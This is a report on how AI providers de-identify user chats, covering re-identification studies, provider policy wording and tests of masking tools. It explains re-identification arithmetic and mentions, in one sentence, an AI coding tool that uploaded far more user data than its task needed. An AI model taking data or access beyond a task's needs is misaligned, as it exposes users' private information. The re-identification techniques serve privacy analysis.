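# De-identified user data at AI companies: what providers claim, what re-identification studies show, and what an audit could verify

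## What does it mean to de-identify a conversation?

De-identifying records about people means changing them so that they no longer show whom they are about. Hospitals and statistics offices have long de-identified tables by deleting the column of names and releasing the rest. Companies that run large AI chatbots, called providers in this report, now use the term for conversations. They hold their users' chats, train new models on some of them, and describe the data as de-identified. How strong that claim is depends on who makes it, under which law, and about which copy of the conversation.

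A hypothetical nurse in a town of 20,000 people asks a chatbot to improve a letter to her manager about night shifts. During the conversation, she mentions that she is a twin, complains about missing cello rehearsals, and asks about the side effects of an epilepsy drug. The letter ends with her full name and phone number.

### Where the conversation sits, and who might look

The provider first stores her chat in a log, along with her account and the time she wrote it. If the provider picks the chat for training, it copies the chat into a training set, the large body of text a model learns from. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts such text better. Models can reproduce some passages from their training text, which researchers call memorisation, but the trained model holds no file containing her letter. Deleting the log doesn't remove the training copy, and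 deleting both doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

The same text can be anonymous to one person and identifiable to another, because people differ in which copies they can reach and what they already know. An employee or contractor may read the log and may also be able to look up the account. An outside recipient, such as a research group, gets the text without the account records. Once the text is public or has leaked, a stranger with a search engine can also try to identify the user. Someone who uses the finished model sees neither the log nor the training set and can only question the model and study its answers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of the European Union's data protection authorities, also lists friends, colleagues and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals among those who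 might identify a person. Acquaintances rarely get hold of the data, but they need very little of it. A colleague on the same ward would probably recognise the nurse from one paragraph.

### What a provider can take out

The nurse's name and phone number are direct identifiers because either one is enough to identify or contact her. Her job, her town and her instrument are indirect identifiers, since each fits many people but together they help to single her out. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

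A provider has two basic tools. De-linking separates the conversation from the account but may leave the text unchanged. Masking finds identifiers in the text and replaces them with placeholders or blanks. If the provider de-links the nurse's chat and masks her name and number, the rest of the letter stays as she wrote it. Her different conversations may also still share a label after de-linking, which would let a reader combine the details from all of them.

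The terms "pseudonymised", "anonymous" and "de-identified" are easy to confuse. Pseudonymised data does not identify people on its own, but someone keeps extra information that can link it back to them, such as a table matching code numbers to accounts. Data is anonymous if no means reasonably likely to be used could link it to a person. "De-identified" is a looser term than either. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) uses it for data whose explicit identifiers have been removed, generalised or replaced, and warns that people commonly mistake such data for anonymous.

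Re-identification means working out which person a de-identified record belongs to. It nearly always requires auxiliary information, which is anything the attacker already knows or can look up and match against the record. For the nurse, that could be a hospital's staff page or the programme of an amateur orchestra.

Recall and precision describe how well an attack works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) define recall as the share of findable people whom the attacker names correctly, and precision as the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. An attacker who faces 1,000 chats with findable authors, makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right has a precision of 90% and a recall of only 9%, but has still identified 90 people. The same measures apply to masking, where recall is the share of identifiers in the text that the tool finds,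 and precision is the share of its deletions that were identifiers.

### Singling out, linking, inferring

European regulators distinguish three ways anonymization can fail. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) first set them out, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, has now refined them.

Singling out means isolating one person's record, even without a name. The EDPB's test is whether the data contains a combination of details that only one individual has. If only one in a million chats comes from a nurse who is a twin and plays the cello, anyone who later meets such a nurse can recognise the chat.

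Linking means connecting two records about the same person, within one dataset or across two. Someone might link the nurse's chat about night shifts to another chat in which she plans a house move, or to her public profile on a professional network. Each link adds details that make the combined record easier to link again.

Inferring means deducing something that the record does not state. The epilepsy drug suggests that the nurse has epilepsy, although she may have been asking about a patient. An inference can hurt people without isolating any of them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody scored the company culture above 3 out of 5. The manager now knows that every member of the team is critical, without having seen anyone's individual answers. Under the board's test, a deduction about a person counts as a failure only if it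 depends on that person's own data having been included. Anyone can guess from "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green, but that guess does not depend on data about Connor.

### Counting the candidates

Ordinary details can quickly reduce the number of people a conversation could describe. Suppose that 1% of the people in the nurse's town are nurses, 3% are twins and 0.5% play the cello. If these traits are independent, multiplying the three shares by the town's population gives the expected number of people who fit all three.

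| Detail in the chat | Assumed share | People expected to fit so far | Bits of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 20,000 of 8 billion | 20,000 | 18.6 |
| Works as a nurse | 1% | 200 | 6.6 |
| Is a twin | 3% | 6 | 5.1 |
| Plays the cello | 0.5% | 0.03 | 7.6 |

Six candidates are few enough to check by hand, and adding the cello detail lowers the expected number to 0.03. The nurse exists, so the 0.03 is best read as the number of *other* townspeople who would fit by chance. On these assumptions, there is about a 97% chance that she is the only match.

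The last column restates the calculation in bits, a unit that privacy researchers like. According to a primer by the digital-rights group EFF, a fact that holds for a share *p* of people carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a fact true of half the population carries one bit and halves the number of possible people. The nurse has disclosed about 38 bits, and about 33 are enough to single out one person among the 8 billion alive, since 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion.

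This calculation assumes that the details are independent, so that nurses are twins and cellists exactly as often as everybody else. The correct calculation takes each share among the people who are left, multiplying by the share of the town's nurses who are twins, then by the share of those twins who play the cello. The EFF primer shows how large the difference can be. A star sign is worth 3.58 bits on its own, 1.63 if one already knows that the person's birthday is in December, and nothing if one knows the exact birthday. In the nurse's case, a twin sister who stayed in the same town, trained at the same hospital and took the same music lessons would fit every detail, but the figure of 0.03 does not account for her.

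The error can also run the other way, making a rare combination look common. Sweeney gives the example of a man born in 1954 whose Chicago postcode covered mainly a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. She concluded that single shares do not in general predict how rare a combination is, so one has to count the combination in the actual population. A product like the one in the table is therefore a rough guide to how quickly added details narrow the candidates, but weak evidence about any particular person.

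A record can be unique without being tied to a name. ITIF's *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), a rebuttal from a technology-policy think tank, complained that campaigners had blurred this distinction. The paper is right that a unique record identifies nobody until a second source ties the same details to a name, so identification depends on the auxiliary information available. A nurse whose orchestra prints its members' names is easier to identify than one who plays alone at home, even if their chats are word for word the same.

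### Three cases from before the chatbots

In the field's best-known estimate, Sweeney used summaries of the 1990 US census to calculate that postcode, sex and full date of birth were likely to make 87% of Americans unique, or 216 million of 248 million. The share was 53% with town in place of postcode, and 18% with county. American states were collecting hospital records at the time, and often passed them on with these three details but no names. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, and it had the same three details next to names and addresses. The same arithmetic applies as in the nurse's case: two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birthdays make 365,000 combinations, for 54,805 voters.

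Golle repeated the 87% estimate with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Both figures count people whose combination of the three details is unique, but attempts to name people succeed less often. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a test in which Sweeney's team searched voter rolls and other public records for about 579 volunteers from a public genome project who had disclosed all three details. The team named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames. In the terms defined above, precision was about 97% and recall about 40%.

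The second case most closely resembles a chat log. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries for researchers, with a number in place of each user's name. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, followed one number through three months of searches. These included searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, houses sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The two *New York Times* reporters identified the user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Much of the harm came from labeling all her searches with the same number, which linked clues that would have revealed little separately. The searches could also mislead, because those on tremors and bipolar disorder made Arnold look ill when she had been reading up on her friends' complaints.

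Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a programming contest, again without names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their method scored every record on how well it fit the known ratings and dates, giving obscure films more weight than popular ones. It accepted the best record as a match only if it scored well above the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%.

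Netflix had said that it altered some of the data. The two researchers compared two acquaintances' records with the originals and found at most 1 of 306 ratings changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other. Including more people in the dataset would not have helped much either. If a wrong record matches any given fact at most half the time, each new fact at least halves the expected number of false matches, so an attacker needs three or four more facts for a dataset ten times as large.

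Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the ratings with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches. They used one matched record to guess at a man's politics and religion, which they had no basis for guessing from his public reviews. They called the comparison a proof of concept. They could not independently confirm either match, and the sample was far too small to show what share of reviewers the method could identify.

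In each case the publisher had removed the names, kept each person's details together, and overlooked a second source that held some of the same details. The kind of detail that could identify people changed between Sweeney and Netflix. A hospital can reduce a date of birth to a year, but with hundreds of film ratings per person, nobody can predict which ones an attacker will know. Looking back after a decade in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) concluded that a few facts together identify a person, even when none of them is unique. They still saw some use for de-identification inside a company, where it can "keep honest people honest" by making staff less tempted to look somebody up.

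A long chat is at least as rich in identifying details as a list of film ratings, yet for years people who wrote under pseudonyms online went largely unidentified. Lermen and colleagues attribute this to the labour involved. An algorithm could match ratings because each one had a title, score and date, but free text needed a skilled person to read it, spot the clues and search for each one, and few targets were worth the hours. They call this protection "practical obscurity". In the AOL case, it took two reporters to name one woman out of more than 650,000 users. The other users were protected mostly by the labour of reading their searches, and AI agents can now do that work cheaply.

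## What do the providers claim?

Now that AI agents can cheaply search for the person behind a chat, a user's protection depends mostly on what the provider removed from it. Providers make promises about this removal in privacy policies, help pages and notices inside the chat window. These promises cover people who use a chatbot through their own accounts, since business customers have separate contracts.

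### The wording, company by company

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, says that the company aggregates or de-identifies personal data "so that it no longer identifies you". The company promises to keep such data in that form and not to attempt re-identification "unless required by law". Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, has the same wording. Both policies cover training on chats in a separate paragraph that doesn't mention de-identification. In an information sheet from August 2025, however, OpenAI (2025) says that it filters out identifying details and detaches conversations from accounts before training on them, so "training data is not linked to individuals". The company also describes an in-house tool, Privacy Filter, that masks names, phone numbers and emails. It lists the tool among its steps for training data in general but doesn't say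 whether every chat passes through it.

Anthropic makes its claims mostly on undated help pages. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, online in August 2026, says that the company automatically de-links chats from the user ID, such as an email address, before using them, and that it will use tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that de-linking happens before any review and that only a small number of staff involved in training have access. The same page advises users to be careful about sharing health records, passwords and bank details.

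Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, compared the new version with the one from January and found an added pledge not to re-identify de-identified data "except as permitted by law". This exception is broader than OpenAI's, which covers only what the law requires. Read literally, Anthropic's pledge rules out only what was already illegal. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the July changes, does not mention the pledge. Under an older clause, Anthropic separates chats that its systems flag as harmful from the user ID before training its safety models on them, but says it may re-identify them to enforce its rules against the user.

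In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (dated 29 June 2026, with accompanying questions and answers updated on 10 August), Google says that it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, the outside firms that supply some of the people who rate and correct the chatbot's answers. This promise doesn't cover reviewers Google employs directly. Google also tells users that their Gemini settings don't control its use of their chats to create "anonymized data", which it doesn't define.

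Google says that before it stores a user's location, it widens it to an area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. No other company's wording here includes a number that an outsider could check. The rule covers only location data from the device, however, and Google warns that places mentioned in the conversation, such as the hypothetical nurse's town, may remain there.

Microsoft gives the most detailed list of what it removes, in a privacy FAQ for its Copilot chatbot that was online in May 2026. It says that before training it removes "information that may identify you", such as names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, device and account identifiers, and "sensitive personal data". It says it also removes identifying details from uploaded images and blurs faces. Removing all sensitive personal data would remove much of the content of many medical conversations,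 and Microsoft doesn't explain how it decides what to remove. Microsoft's first announcement that it would train on consumer data, *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, gives the same list under the promise "Your data will not be used to identify you".

Meta is vaguer. In an undated disclosure about its training data, it says its processing "may include" "de-identifying and aggregating certain data", without saying which data. In *Privacy Matters* (2023), the company said it tuned its models to limit the chance of one user's private information appearing in answers to someone else.

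*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six American developers, including Amazon, in May 2025. It found nothing about AI training in Amazon's main privacy policy, but a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot told users that the company might review and retain their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The study found no statement that Amazon de-identifies chats for training, although Amazon did remove users' names from shared chats that it posted for search engines to index.

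xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, promises in its policy of 5 May 2026 to delete conversations within 30 days of a request, unless it needs them for "legal, compliance, or safety purposes", as ConductAtlas records. A promise to delete says nothing about what the company does with a chat in the meantime. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a university index of how open AI developers are, gave xAI no points for telling users that their data goes into its models. In July 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, made a much broader promise. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), its coding tool had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes in a test where the task needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk, its chief executive, responded that the company would delete all user data uploaded until then.

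### Four claims of rising strength

These statements amount to four different claims, and the nurse's letter illustrates the differences. If the provider only removes the link to her account, her name and phone number stay in the letter. If it also masks direct identifiers, the twin sister, the cello and the town remain. To claim that nobody could reasonably identify her, the provider would have to deal with those details too, and with what other people know about her. The fourth claim, that the trained model reveals nothing about her, is about the model rather than the text, so a provider could in principle honour it while keeping a copy of her letter with her name in it in the training set.

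| Provider | Account link cut | Direct identifiers masked | Nobody could identify the author | Model reveals nothing about the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, before training | Says it filters "identifying information" | Comes closest: "no longer identifies you" | Only tries to reduce repetition of training data |
| Anthropic | Yes, but reversible for flagged chats | Filters or obscures "sensitive data" | Mentions anonymising some data for research | Only trains the model not to repeat personal data |
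| Google | Yes, before chats go to outside reviewers | Partly, for chats that draw on connected apps | Mentions "anonymized data" | No claim |
| Microsoft | Removes account identifiers | Yes, with a list | Promises not to use the data to identify users | Comes closest: models learn "not to memorize specific conversations" |
| Meta | No clear claim | "May" de-identify "certain data" | No claim | Only tries to limit leaks to other users |
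| Amazon (2025) | No claim | No claim for training data | No claim | No claim |
| xAI | None in the clauses quoted | None in the clauses quoted | None in the clauses quoted | None in the clauses quoted |

Companies most often claim to cut the link to the user's account, which is also the easiest claim to fulfill because it doesn't require reading the text. Masking is harder to define because the companies describe different targets. Anthropic's term, "sensitive data," differs from identifying data, since a diagnosis is sensitive but fits thousands of people, and a full name can identify someone without being sensitive. Google's claim is narrower. According to a June 2026 copy of Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, before training on chats that draw on a user's other apps, the company either reduces personal information or applies techniques such as differential privacy,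 a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. It makes an exception for work on abuse or harm.

OpenAI's phrase "no longer identifies you" could mean that the data no longer contains the user's name and contact details, which masking might achieve. It could also mean that nobody can work out who the user is, which is a far stronger claim. OpenAI doesn't say which it means. It also promises not to re-identify the data, but a recipient of the data might still be able to.

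None of the companies claims outright that its model reveals nothing. Microsoft says it trains its models to learn general relationships in language, "not to memorize specific conversations", which describes the purpose of training rather than a measured result. It also says that it tests its models and filters their output to prevent them from reproducing training data, precautions it would hardly need if the models retained nothing. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to disclose personal data from training "even if prompted". That claim is about the model's behavior, and a model could retain a phone number but decline to give it out.

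The companies say little about how they mask personal data and almost nothing about how often masking fails or who has checked it. Anthropic refers to "tools and processes" derived from its other privacy work. OpenAI advertises "state-of-the-art precision" for Privacy Filter in its 2025 sheet, but gives no figure there. Precision would also be the wrong measure for a worried user, because a tool that deletes 100 names and nothing else has perfect precision even if it leaves another 100 names in the text. That user needs to know the tool's recall, which is the share of names it removes. None of the companies gives a recall figure in these statements or names an outside body that has tested its claim.

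### What hangs on the claim

Companies often apply looser rules to chats they regard as de-identified, including rules on how long they keep them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, online in July 2026, says the company may keep chats in a "de-identified format" for up to five years if the user allows training. If the user doesn't, the company keeps them for 30 days, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

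| Provider | Ordinary retention | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified for training, with no stated limit; data needed for safety or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Up to 5 years in training pipelines if the user allows training; deleted chats leave storage within 30 days | Flagged chats, 2 years, and their safety scores, 7 years; feedback, 5 years; data de-identified for research, no stated limit |
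| Google | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit; 72 hours for temporary chats | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years |
| Microsoft | 18 months by default, or until the user deletes the chat | Not stated in the FAQ |
| Meta | As long as it needs the data for its products, legal duties or other interests, in wording that King and colleagues quote | No separate period stated |
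| Amazon | No limit, on King and colleagues' reading in 2025 | No separate period stated |
| xAI | Up to 30 days after a deletion request | Data needed for legal, compliance or safety reasons, as ConductAtlas records |

A stated retention limit can be unclear, and companies can change it later. In an undated notice about training data, Anthropic lists user chats among its sources and says that it may reuse training material for newer models. It gives no maximum retention period and decides how long to keep the data partly by how long it remains necessary for "future versions". The notice covers data from many sources, so the five-year limit for chats may still apply, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the two statements relate. Axios reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days for safety work, despite agreements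 with some customers to retain nothing.

The claim that data is de-identified also affects who may receive it. OpenAI says that vendors who handle personal data must follow its instructions and use the data only for their work for OpenAI. It also shares de-identified data with "third parties" to help improve its services, but sets no such conditions for this in its policy. This does little harm if the de-identification is good, but if it's poor, users lose the restrictions on who may see their data once it leaves the company. Microsoft says that outside research organisations may review Copilot conversation logs to improve safety, but doesn't state in its FAQ whether it de-identifies the logs first.

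### Can a user delete a de-identified chat?

Suppose the nurse has allowed OpenAI to train on her chats and deletes her letter after a month. The company promises to remove it within 30 days, unless it "has already been de-identified and disassociated from your account" for training. OpenAI doesn't say when that happens, so she can't know whether she deleted the letter too late. Similarly, Google keeps chats that outside reviewers have seen for up to three years after users delete their history, and explains that these chats are no longer connected to their accounts.

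This exception follows from the claim that the data is de-identified. The company can find and delete the nurse's chat in its training data only if something still links the chat to her. The more thoroughly it has removed such links, the less it can do when she asks for deletion.

Anthropic says that it holds training data in de-identified form and that it won't train future models on a chat the user has deleted. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off the training setting also keeps previously stored chats out of future training runs. To exclude these chats, the company has to recognise which training copies came from that user, but it doesn't describe how it does this. It may keep a code that links each copy to the original chat, in which case the data is pseudonymised rather than anonymous. It might instead compare the training copies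 with current chat histories before each run, but this also requires a way of matching the two.

Finding a de-identified chat is less difficult than it first looks, because its text can link it to the original. As long as OpenAI holds both the original chat and the training copy, it could search the copies for a distinctive sentence from the letter, even if the nurse's name is masked. After the original is gone, she could supply the sentence from her own records. So "we cannot find it" will often mean that the company has chosen not to look. That choice is defensible, because a system built to search de-identified chats for one user's words could also be used to identify people.

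A provider could also attach a random code to each training copy, give the code to the user and keep no record of who received which code. The nurse could then present her code to have her letter deleted, and the company could learn nothing about her from the code until she did. Users would have to keep their codes, and the text itself could still identify the user. None of the seven companies offers such a scheme in the wording quoted here.

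Whichever route a company takes, deletion can remove a user's data from the training set but not from models already trained on it. Anthropic says explicitly that the data stays in its trained models and in training runs already under way.

### The Stanford study, and what has changed since

King and her colleagues at Stanford made the most systematic comparison of these documents. They chose six American developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following links to related pages, and opening new accounts to see what the chatbots showed users. They sorted the statements by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

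King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the others, because the study's comparison table marks its practice as "Not Specified" and the conclusion is based on the notice inside Nova. They also found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, and that all six companies seemed to keep some data indefinitely for purposes such as safety investigations. The companies usually didn't train on business customers' data unless those customers opted in, which the researchers called a two-tiered system.

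The researchers found that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic suggested they might de-identify personal data used in training, while Amazon, Google and Meta didn't say. Only Microsoft listed the identifiers it removed from chats. None of the six companies made clear when, or whether, it unlinked chats from users' identities. Companies often put important details outside the main policy, and the researchers needed six documents to establish OpenAI's stated practices alone. Because they could only examine what companies disclosed, the researchers allowed that some might remove identifiers without mentioning it.

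Several policies have changed since May 2025. That August, Anthropic went from training on chats only if users switched the setting on to training on them unless users switch it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The Stanford team took account of this change before publishing, but could not have covered Anthropic's re-identification pledge, which came a year later. OpenAI previously said that it "may also aggregate or de-identify" personal data, and now says that it does so.

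The companies have also widened the range of data they use. As late as December 2025, Microsoft told Copilot users that it did not train on their uploaded files, whatever their settings. By May 2026 it included those files unless the user had opted out. Meta brought AI chats under its main privacy policy in December 2025 and now uses them to personalise experiences and advertising (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). To show a user advertisements based on her chats, Meta has to know which chats are hers, so it needs an identifiable version even if it removes identifying details from a training copy.

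## How is identifying information removed from chats, and how much gets through?

De-identification methods range from unlinking chats from accounts to training on artificial conversations instead of real ones. Providers don't publish how often their masking of identifying information fails, so the best evidence comes from tests of the masking tools. OpenAI has released one of its tools with test scores, and independent researchers have tested it and several others.

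### Cutting the link to the account

De-linking leaves the text of a chat unchanged, so the chat remains just as useful, but it still contains any identifying details the user typed, including the name and phone number in the hypothetical nurse's letter.

De-linking can also leave a user's conversations linked to each other, just as AOL's numbered logs left each user's searches linked. WildChat is a public collection of one million ChatGPT conversations. Its creators gave people free access to the chatbot in exchange for permission to collect their chats. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), a study that used the collection, WildChat's creators replaced each user's IP address, the number of an internet connection, with a scrambled code. They published these codes along with details of the user's browser, which could let a reader work out which conversations came from the same person.

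### Pattern rules and named-entity recognition

The simplest masking tools look for fixed patterns, such as an @ sign between two strings of characters or a run of digits as long as a phone number. They're fast and easy to inspect, but they can't find names, which have no fixed format. They also raise many false alarms. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) applied a set of these rules to the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and got 1,275,862 hits for phone numbers. Based on a sample checked by hand, only about 22% of those hits were real, compared with 77% for email addresses. The study checked only the hits, so it doesn't show how many phone numbers the rules missed.

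Named-entity recognition adds a statistical model that labels words as people, places or organisations based on the surrounding text. It can learn to label "Florence" as a person in one sentence and a city in another. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines this method with pattern rules. WildChat's makers used Presidio and some rules of their own to remove names, phone numbers, emails, credit card numbers and web addresses. *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found "deeply personal self-disclosures" in WildChat and reports alerting the dataset's maintainers. A person can describe an illness or a failing marriage without using any words these tools are built to detect.

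Presidio does worst on the most sensitive details. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, it found 7% of the details classed as highly sensitive, while the general-purpose language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. The sensitivity classes are rough, because agreement on them was weak after correcting for chance, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Presidio also found only 2% of the details that the text mentioned in part.

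### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

A more advanced method is a trained token classifier, a language model that labels every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of writing text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter works this way, and anyone can download a version of it. OpenAI (2026) published the filter's model card, or technical description, on 22 April. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) updated it in August in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*.

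Privacy Filter started as a text-generating model, which predicts each token from those before it. OpenAI changed it to use the text on both sides of a token and trained it to find eight categories of information: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can mask text without sending it to anyone else.

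For each token, the model estimates the probability of 33 possible labels. Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside or end of an identifier, or an identifier that is only one token long. The remaining label means that there is nothing to mask. Here is how the scheme applies to a sentence from the model card, if every word counts as one token:

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Ben | Name, beginning |
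| Morgan | Name, end |
| lives | Nothing to mask |
| at | Nothing to mask |
| 12 | Address, beginning |
| 3rd | Address, inside |
| St. | Address, end |

A second step, called span decoding, compares whole sequences of labels, rules out impossible ones and picks the one with the best overall score. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately could produce an impossible sequence, such as an address that ends without having begun. Users can adjust span decoding to mask more text and miss less identifying information, or the reverse. The masked sentence reads "[PRIVATE_PERSON] lives at [PRIVATE_ADDRESS]."

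A longer example in OpenAI's launch post shows that masking can also remove information that doesn't look particularly private. In a work email signed by a Maya Chen, the filter replaces her name, email address and phone number, but also the date of a product launch and a project file number. A model trained on the masked email would learn how such messages are written, but it wouldn't learn the launch date or file number.

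OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has a precision of 94.04% and a recall of 98.04% on PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of artificial texts in six languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 96%. On a version of the benchmark with corrected labels, OpenAI reports a precision of 96.79%, a recall of 98.08% and an F1 score of 97.43%.

The correction mostly affected precision. De Bourcy and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, review items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark hadn't labeled. It judged that about 10,000 of these were real identifiers that the benchmark had overlooked, and the team stopped counting them as errors. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with all of them. The team tried the same with identifiers that Privacy Filter had apparently missed, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the human reviewers only 85% of the time, so the team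 didn't change those labels. This seems fair, but an identifier that both the benchmark and the filter overlooked still doesn't count as a miss.

These scores also count tokens rather than whole identifiers, so a filter that masks nine of the ten tokens in an address gets 90% of the credit, even if the token it misses is the house number. When de Bourcy and colleagues counted a match only if the filter marked an identifier's exact start and end, F1 fell to 92.6% on the original benchmark and 94.2% on the corrected one. Some boundary errors are harmless, such as masking a comma after a name.

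Performance fell much further on unfamiliar text. On SPY, a set of artificial medical consultations and legal questions, F1 was only 54%, but it rose to 96% after OpenAI tuned the filter on a tenth of the SPY training data. The low starting score partly reflects a difference in definitions, since SPY labels only the writer's own details and counts masking anyone else's name as an error. But recall was also low before tuning, at 79.5%, and rose to 96% after. A provider can fix much of this with labelled examples of the kind of text it wants to mask. OpenAI says it uses a tuned version internally, so the published scores don't directly describe what happens to ChatGPT conversations.

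The filter also depends heavily on clues in the text. In one of OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when an explanation came first ("this is my home landline number"), 57% when the explanation came afterwards and 32% when there was none. Users often paste details into a chat without explaining them. The filter found only 41% of addresses, even when the explanation came first. Recall was also lower for numbers spelled out as words (67%) and for text with odd spacing (63%).

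In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the released version of the filter on 32 datasets and counted only exact matches. It found 85% of the identifiers in data from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k, 82% in SPY's medical texts and 49% in English financial documents, where it often missed details in running text, such as employers' names. It did best on email addresses and phone numbers and worst on people's names and postal addresses, which vary more between cultures. Privacy Filter clearly beat Presidio on every dataset of personal information on which Uppala compared them. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, found 95% of the identifiers in the medical texts.

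### The chance that something gets through

Even with a recall of 98.08%, the filter has many chances to miss an identifier in a long chat history. If a user's history contains 50 identifiers and the filter finds each one independently with a probability of 98.08%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9808^50, or about 62%.

| Recall | 10 identifiers | 50 identifiers | 200 identifiers |
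|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% (hypothetical) | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 98.08% (corrected benchmark) | 18% | 62% | 98% |
| 79.5% (SPY, before tuning) | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which they aren't. A filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it in chat after chat, while a user called John Smith may have nothing exposed. For a given average recall, this clustering means that fewer users have a surviving identifier than the table suggests, but those who do have more of them. These users are also more likely to have uncommon names or to write in languages that the training data covered poorly. The calculation also treats recall per token as recall per identifier.

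A bigger problem is that benchmark recall may not carry over to real chats, which contain typing errors, pasted documents and several languages at once. OpenAI gives no recall figure for real conversations in its launch post or model card. The 62% is best read as an illustration of how small error rates add up, and a given provider's true figure could be much higher or lower. A surviving identifier also doesn't always expose the user, since it might be a first name or someone else's phone number.

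OpenAI says in its launch post that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool", and in the model card it recommends using the tool as one of several layers of protection.

### What perfect masking would leave

Even if the filter worked perfectly on the nurse's chat, it would leave her indirect identifiers, because its eight categories don't include jobs, family relationships, hobbies or medicines. OpenAI trained the filter to keep context that isn't closely tied to a particular person. Without that context, there would be little reason to train on the conversation.

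Older tests of masking mostly did not account for this problem. The Text Anonymization Benchmark (Pilán and colleagues, 2022) was a useful step because it used real documents, court cases in which people marked by hand what a tool should mask. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that such benchmarks are expensive to extend and that recall, the share of marked details a tool masks, gives every detail equal weight. A tool can score well by masking many harmless details while missing one rare detail that identifies the person.

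RAT-Bench instead measures whether someone could identify the person from what remains. Krčo and colleagues took details such as state, date of birth and occupation for 100 people from US census data, and invented matching names and phone numbers. A language model then wrote a transcript of a medical appointment, chatbot conversation or meeting based on each person. After a masking tool processed the transcript, a second model tried to guess the person's details. The test counts a person as re-identified if the model recovers a direct identifier, or if the indirect identifiers it recovers give at least a one in five chance of picking out the right person in the US population.

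| Treatment of the text | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's masking instructions | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, given the right list of details | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, given Presidio's list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

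The percentages are the share of people re-identified. When details were in standard form, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones. In a separate test on texts with nine indirect identifiers and no direct ones, 60% of people were re-identified after masking with Presidio. This is close to the result for perfect masking of direct identifiers, since the texts had no names or phone numbers for Presidio to miss.

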